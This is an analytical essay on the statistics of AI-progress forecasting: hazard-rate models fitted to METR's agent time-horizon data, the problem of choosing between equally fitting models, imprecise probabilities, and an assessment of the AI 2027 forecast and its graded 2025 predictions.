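METR's tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, provide far more data, but two curves that fit the data about equally well still disagree badly outside its range. Time here means the length of a task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, not calendar time, so the results don't give a date for any milestone. The "survival function" is the chance that an agent completes a task of a given length, and the hazard is the chance per minute of task that it fails.

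The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier suggested that this hazard is constant. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it then has a 25% chance with a two-hour task and 12.5% with a three-hour one. In general, with a 50% time horizon of h, the chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h)

The model has only one adjustable number and fits the data reasonably well, so he thought it should be the default until evidence overturned it.

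Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, says that such evidence now exists. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. A constant hazard is the special case in which the Weibull's shape parameter, k, is 1, so a Weibull can never fit worse, and a better fit alone would prove little. Ord changed his mind because the estimate of k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every AI model, which means that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The estimate was about 0.6 for most AI models and about 0.37 for people.

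The table shows the effect for agents, or people, with the same 50% horizon of one hour. With a Weibull curve, the chance of success is 0.5^((t/h)^k).

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Replacing a constant hazard with a k of 0.6 makes agents look much better at long tasks and worse at short ones. Ord notes that this trade-off means a lower k isn't clearly good or bad. With a constant hazard, an agent with a one-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds, compared with 3 seconds when k is 0.6.

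The hazard can also fall without the agent becoming more reliable as it works. If its failure rate is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others, the average hazard will fall, as the job-finding rate did in the unemployment example.

Ord found that k had barely changed as models improved. Almost all the progress came from changes in the Weibull's other parameter, which lower the hazard by the same proportion at every task length. He had expected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because it had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, as a model with a lower k, closer to that of humans, would. But its estimated k was similar to that of the other models. He says this puzzles him and suspects there is too little data on any individual model.

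METR uses a different curve, the *log-logistic*, in which the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length. Like the Weibull, it has two adjustable parameters, and it fits the data slightly better. But the Weibull's 99% horizon is only one twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord accepts that the data don't favour the Weibull, but he slightly prefers it because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons, although a lot of useful work requires that level of reliability.

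More tests could settle this, unlike the question of which curve to draw through a researcher's three answers about 2100. But METR would need about 1,500 independent attempts at tasks of roughly the same length to measure a 99% success rate to within half a percentage point.

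## Which uses of a forecast are weakened

Not knowing which chain of stages is right weakens some uses of a forecast but not others. In the earlier example, one stage averages 2 years and the other averages 5, and their order doesn't affect the probability of reaching the milestone by any given date. Suppose engineering comes before experiments, but the forecaster doesn't know which of the two is shorter on average.

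### Questions about the date

A government deciding whether to start a preparation programme may need only the chance that the milestone arrives within five years, which is 44% whether engineering is the short stage or the long one. Similarly, if a decision's consequences depend only on the arrival date, it doesn't matter how many chains share the same distribution of dates.

Scarce data can still make the probability badly wrong. The 44% is calculated as if the averages of 2 and 5 years were known, but in the earlier example, observing four stages finished in ten years left the expected wait for three more anywhere between 3 and 27 years.

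The choice of curve also matters for very early and very late dates. The earlier Weibull and lognormal curves passed through the same two points, but the chance of arrival reaches 1% after 8 months on the Weibull and 13 months on the lognormal. It reaches 99% after 34 years on the Weibull and 89 years on the lognormal. Anyone who wants a safeguard in place before the chance of arrival passes 1%, or a fund that lasts until the milestone has almost certainly arrived, is relying on the forecaster's choice of curve.

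### Questions about the stages

Now suppose that engineering ends. The milestone has an 18% chance of arriving in the next year if engineering was the 2-year stage, and a 39% chance if it was the 5-year stage. Two forecasters who disagreed only about which stage was which would have given the same forecast for every date until then, but their probabilities for the next year now differ by about a factor of two.

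The predicted effect of a policy also depends on whether engineering is the short stage or the long one. A licensing rule that doubled the average length of the engineering stage would raise the mean wait from 7 years to 9 if engineering is the short stage, and to 12 if it is the long one. The chance of waiting more than 20 years would rise from 3% to 6% in the first case and 17% in the second. Funding that halved the engineering stage would reduce the mean wait to 6 years in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

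Predicting the effect of an action requires knowing what causes what, and a good record of predictions doesn't establish that. The essay *Arithmetic models better than you think* gives the example of someone who treats chickenpox with make-up because patients with visible blisters do worse.

A policy that slows every stage by the same factor is an exception. If both stages take twice as long, the mean doubles to 14 years and the chance of arrival within ten years falls from 78% to 44%, the original chance of arrival within five years. The result is the same for every chain with the same distribution of arrival times. But few real policies would slow every stage equally. A limit on computing power, for example, would probably slow experiments more than it slowed programming.

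The AI Futures Project wants to answer questions like this. In August 2026 it added a simulation of the leading AI system's training run to its model, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this makes it possible to predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power for AI development. Those predictions depend on the model having the right components in the right places, which even a long run of accurate date forecasts couldn't establish.

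Explaining why a date is likely also requires the right chain. Date probabilities alone can't establish that a milestone will come soon because AI will speed up AI research. The earlier example of the endless chain showed that four equal stages with no feedback can give every date the same probability as a chain with feedback. The explanation may still be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from inside the process, for instance from measurements of how much AI helps researchers.

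### What the prior leaves in the answer

A Bayesian forecaster can deal with all of these questions by giving each possible chain a probability. She starts with a *prior*, her probabilities before seeing the data. She then multiplies each chain's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose a forecaster's prior gives an 80% chance that engineering is the short stage and a 20% chance that it is the long one. She can observe only whether the milestone has arrived. Four years without it are equally probable under both chains, so her probabilities stay at 80% and 20%. A thousand completed projects of the same kind wouldn't change them either if she saw only the total times. Statisticians call the likelihood *flat* between two such chains.

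Her forecast for the licensing rule is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 12 = 9.6 years. A colleague who started at 20% gets 11.4 years, and they will disagree for as long as they see only totals. Both forecasts are coherent, which means that no combination of bets a forecaster considers fair would guarantee her a loss. But only the 7 years came from the data and the rest is the forecasters' own opinion, so the forecast of 9.6 years is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

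Data on the total time can still change a forecaster's view of a stage if her prior links the two. If she is sure that engineering takes between 20% and 40% of the total and learns that the total averages 7 years, she can infer that engineering averages between 1.4 and 2.8 years, but the data don't change her 20% and 40% bounds.

Something similar happened in the April 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027*. METR's series was too short to show whether the trend was accelerating or steady, so Lifland and Jurkovic weighted the two possibilities by judgement, and those weights were almost unchanged in the forecast's output.

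### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some statisticians and philosophers think the forecaster shouldn't have to choose 80%. If she can't give a reason for preferring 80% to 60%, she can keep a set of probabilities, say from 20% to 80%, and update each one by Bayes' rule. This approach, called *imprecise probability*, differs from being very unsure, because a forecaster who gives a 50% chance is as unsure as she can be about a yes-or-no question but has still committed to one number and to every bet that follows from it.

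The economist Charles Manski has long argued for a similar approach in statistics, which starts with the range of values consistent with the data alone and then shows how much each added assumption narrows it. If 80% of people answer a survey and 60% of those say yes, the share of all the people surveyed who would say yes is between 48% and 68%, depending on what the missing people would have said. To report a single figure of 60%, one has to assume that the missing people would have said yes at the same rate as those who answered.

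Applied to the licensing rule, this method gives:

| What the forecaster assumes | Mean wait if engineering takes twice as long |
|---|---|
| Engineering is some part of the 7 years | 7 to 14 years |
| There are two exponential stages, possibly with setbacks | 9 to 12 years |
| There are no setbacks and engineering is the shorter stage | 9 years |

Manski calls this general pattern the "law of decreasing credibility". Stronger assumptions give a narrower answer but less reason to believe it. Readers can at least stop at the last row of the table whose assumptions they accept.

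The main objection is that an honest range is often too wide to plan with. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied. If half of those who replied had given some answer, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 5% to 95%. Choosing the ends of a range also takes judgement, since 20% and 80% are no easier to defend than a single number. Widening the range to 0% and 100% doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule leaves both figures unchanged whatever the evidence, so the range would never narrow.

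A range can be useful when there is a way to hedge. Suppose the funder can pay to halve one of the two stages. Halving the long one reduces the mean wait to 4.5 years, and halving the short one reduces it to 6. If she gives a 55% chance that engineering is the short stage, she should pay for faster experiments, because the expected wait is then 5.18 years, compared with 5.33 for faster engineering. At 45%, she should pay for faster engineering. Without grounds for preferring one probability to the other, she cannot justify either choice. If half the money has half the effect, she can split it to make each stage a quarter shorter, which gives an expected wait of 5.25 years whatever the probability is. At either 55% or 45%, this is less than a month longer than the better choice, and she does not have to pick a probability without evidence.

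Zvi judges plans for AI in a similar way, although he also states a rough probability. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that nothing decisive can happen in 2027, or if it assumes that everything will happen then and has no fallback. That advice works for a very wide range of dates, but it doesn't help someone who can make only one plan and so needs a probability.

The likelihood is flat for the stages, so I expect most readers to learn more about them from a range than from an average over the forecaster's prior. For the arrival date, a single distribution is easier to use and score, as long as the forecaster says which parts come from data.

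### Do detailed models add anything?

The argument over *AI 2027* is partly about whether a model's detail justifies the precision of its output. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight compares two methods. In both, the forecaster thinks hard and makes up some numbers, but in the second she also makes up a mathematical model and puts the numbers into it. Dynomight suggests that people find the second method harder to argue with because the mathematics obscures what the made-up numbers mean.

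On this view, a simulation is worth building when a process follows well-understood rules that interact in complicated ways. Climate models meet both conditions. The number of countries with nuclear weapons doesn't follow well-understood rules, and dynomight would rather trust a talented forecaster who notes that nine countries acquired them in 80 years and starts from a guess of 18 by 2105. The forecast that extended METR's time horizons didn't meet either condition well, since it mostly modelled how fast one number would rise.

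dynomight also thinks the mathematics made the forecast look weaker than it was. Critics such as titotal could find errors in the equations, but those errors are no reason to expect METR's measurements to stop rising.

As an alternative, dynomight drew 50 curves by hand through the measurements and counted how many reached a given time horizon by each year. By 2050, 94% had reached one month of work, 88% one year and 54% ten years. For ten years of work, the published median is late 2037 and the 90% point is 2045. These dates can only describe the curves that reach ten years, because 90% of all the curves can't have done so by 2045 if only 54% have by 2050. The chance of reaching ten years of work by late 2037 is therefore about 27% (half of 54%), not 50%. A reader could easily miss this, so hand-drawn forecasts need checking too, but the check takes two minutes and no code.

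Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies that a definite claim is useful even when it is probably wrong. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific story gives people a hypothesis to examine. Writing down the assumptions also lets other people find mistakes, as titotal did, and the *AI 2027* group's later model corrected several of them.

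The group doesn't claim that its inputs are measurements. Kokotajlo wrote in August that he had guessed the parameters, and Lifland adjusts the model's output because he expects it to contain unknown mistakes. In 2025 Lifland adjusted his median for a superhuman coder from the model's December 2028 to 2030, and in the AI Futures Project's August update he said he was glad he had. Three months later he expected a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027, so the adjustment may have been in the wrong direction.

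dynomight's complaint about modelling a single number has less force against the current model, which includes computing power, research staff and software progress separately. The condition about well-understood rules is harder to meet, because nobody knows the rules by which AI research speeds up.

I think dynomight is mostly right for a reader who only wants a date. Fifty scribbles give a distribution, and their author can't easily hide an assumption in them. But scribbles are useless for predicting what would happen if governments halved the supply of chips. That requires a model that includes chip supply, and readers need to see the model's assumptions because its answer will depend heavily on them.

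### Making a forecast easier to check

The most useful thing a forecaster can do is name, before they end, stages that other people will be able to observe. This makes the likelihood less flat. In the example, engineering has a 63% chance of ending within two years if it is the short stage and a 33% chance if it is the long one. A forecaster who began with an 80% chance that it is short should move to 88% if it ends in that time and to 69% if it doesn't. Watching only for the milestone could not have changed her estimate at all, however many years she watched. She has to say in advance what would count as the end of engineering and who will judge it, because otherwise she can fit the definition to whatever happens.

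It also helps to publish several models that fit equally well. Here are three chains for the same example, including the one with setbacks from the discussion of equivalent chains:

| | Engineering short | Engineering long | Equal stages with setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Mean wait if every stage takes twice as long | 14 years | 14 years | 14 years |
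| Chance of arrival in the year after engineering first ends | 18% | 39% | 24% |
| Mean wait if engineering takes twice as long | 9 years | 12 years | 10.5 years |

Readers who see only the first column can't tell that its top half is much safer to rely on than its bottom half. With all three columns, a forecaster can report the conclusions they share and attach a warning to the other conclusions.

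Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models have a lot in common. The AI Futures Project was surprised that its three methods for dating an Automated Coder (from time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue) gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But all three methods run through the same larger model, and the same people chose the inputs. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of a simple version before he set his inputs for the uplift method. Agreement between three groups working separately would have been much more convincing.

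Finally, forecasters can make predictions about the next year or two and score them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but asks for clearer definitions and for predictions about what should happen before then. Without these, people can't tell whether the forecast was good until the date arrives, when it is too late to prepare.

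Other forecasters have begun to do this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Someone judging only whether progress was "fast" or "slow" overall would have missed one of these errors.

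### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained enough dated numbers for its authors to mark their own work. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) came out in February 2026 and turned each result into a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Reality |
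|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall pace depends on the averaging method. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. But seven of them were about computing power, so the group preferred to average over categories.

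In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grades did distinguish between two versions of the April 2025 forecast. By early 2026, METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the actual model, one that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph that the group had circulated by mistake, so that curve was clearly too steep.

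Time horizons were on schedule for a superhuman coder in March 2027, but this match couldn't show that the model was right about that year. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 at the time, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Neither thought that one matching curve settled the date.

Nor could anyone use the grades to choose between the old model and its replacement. At the end of 2026, a typical path at *AI 2027* speed has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks in the old model and about a year in the new one, a difference of roughly four doublings. A measured horizon of one month would be slightly ahead of schedule by the first model and more than three doublings behind by the second. The measurement could therefore count against one of these paths, if METR can still make it, but the AI Futures Project expects horizons to become harder to measure as AI improves.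 It also doubts that anyone will be able to say with much confidence at the end of 2026 whether the rapid phase will begin in 2027.

The later stages had no grades, because none of the 2025 predictions concerned how long AI would take to get from coding to running research. One of the poor grades was also ambiguous. AI's contribution to the speed of software research was behind schedule mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. By the end of 2025, the revised estimate had only reached about the level the scenario had assumed at the start.

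Part of the rise to 70–90% of the pace in the August update may come from a change in the list of predictions, because the group had dropped some old ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Small differences in the pace also change the forecast date a good deal. Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 0.75 would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 and 0.6 would put it in early 2028.

By November, the acceleration due to AI, which had looked far behind *AI 2027*, appeared to be ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it is five months ahead if METR's estimate from inside Anthropic is right. That result separated the group's simulated histories much more than the February grades had, because so few of the histories had matched it.
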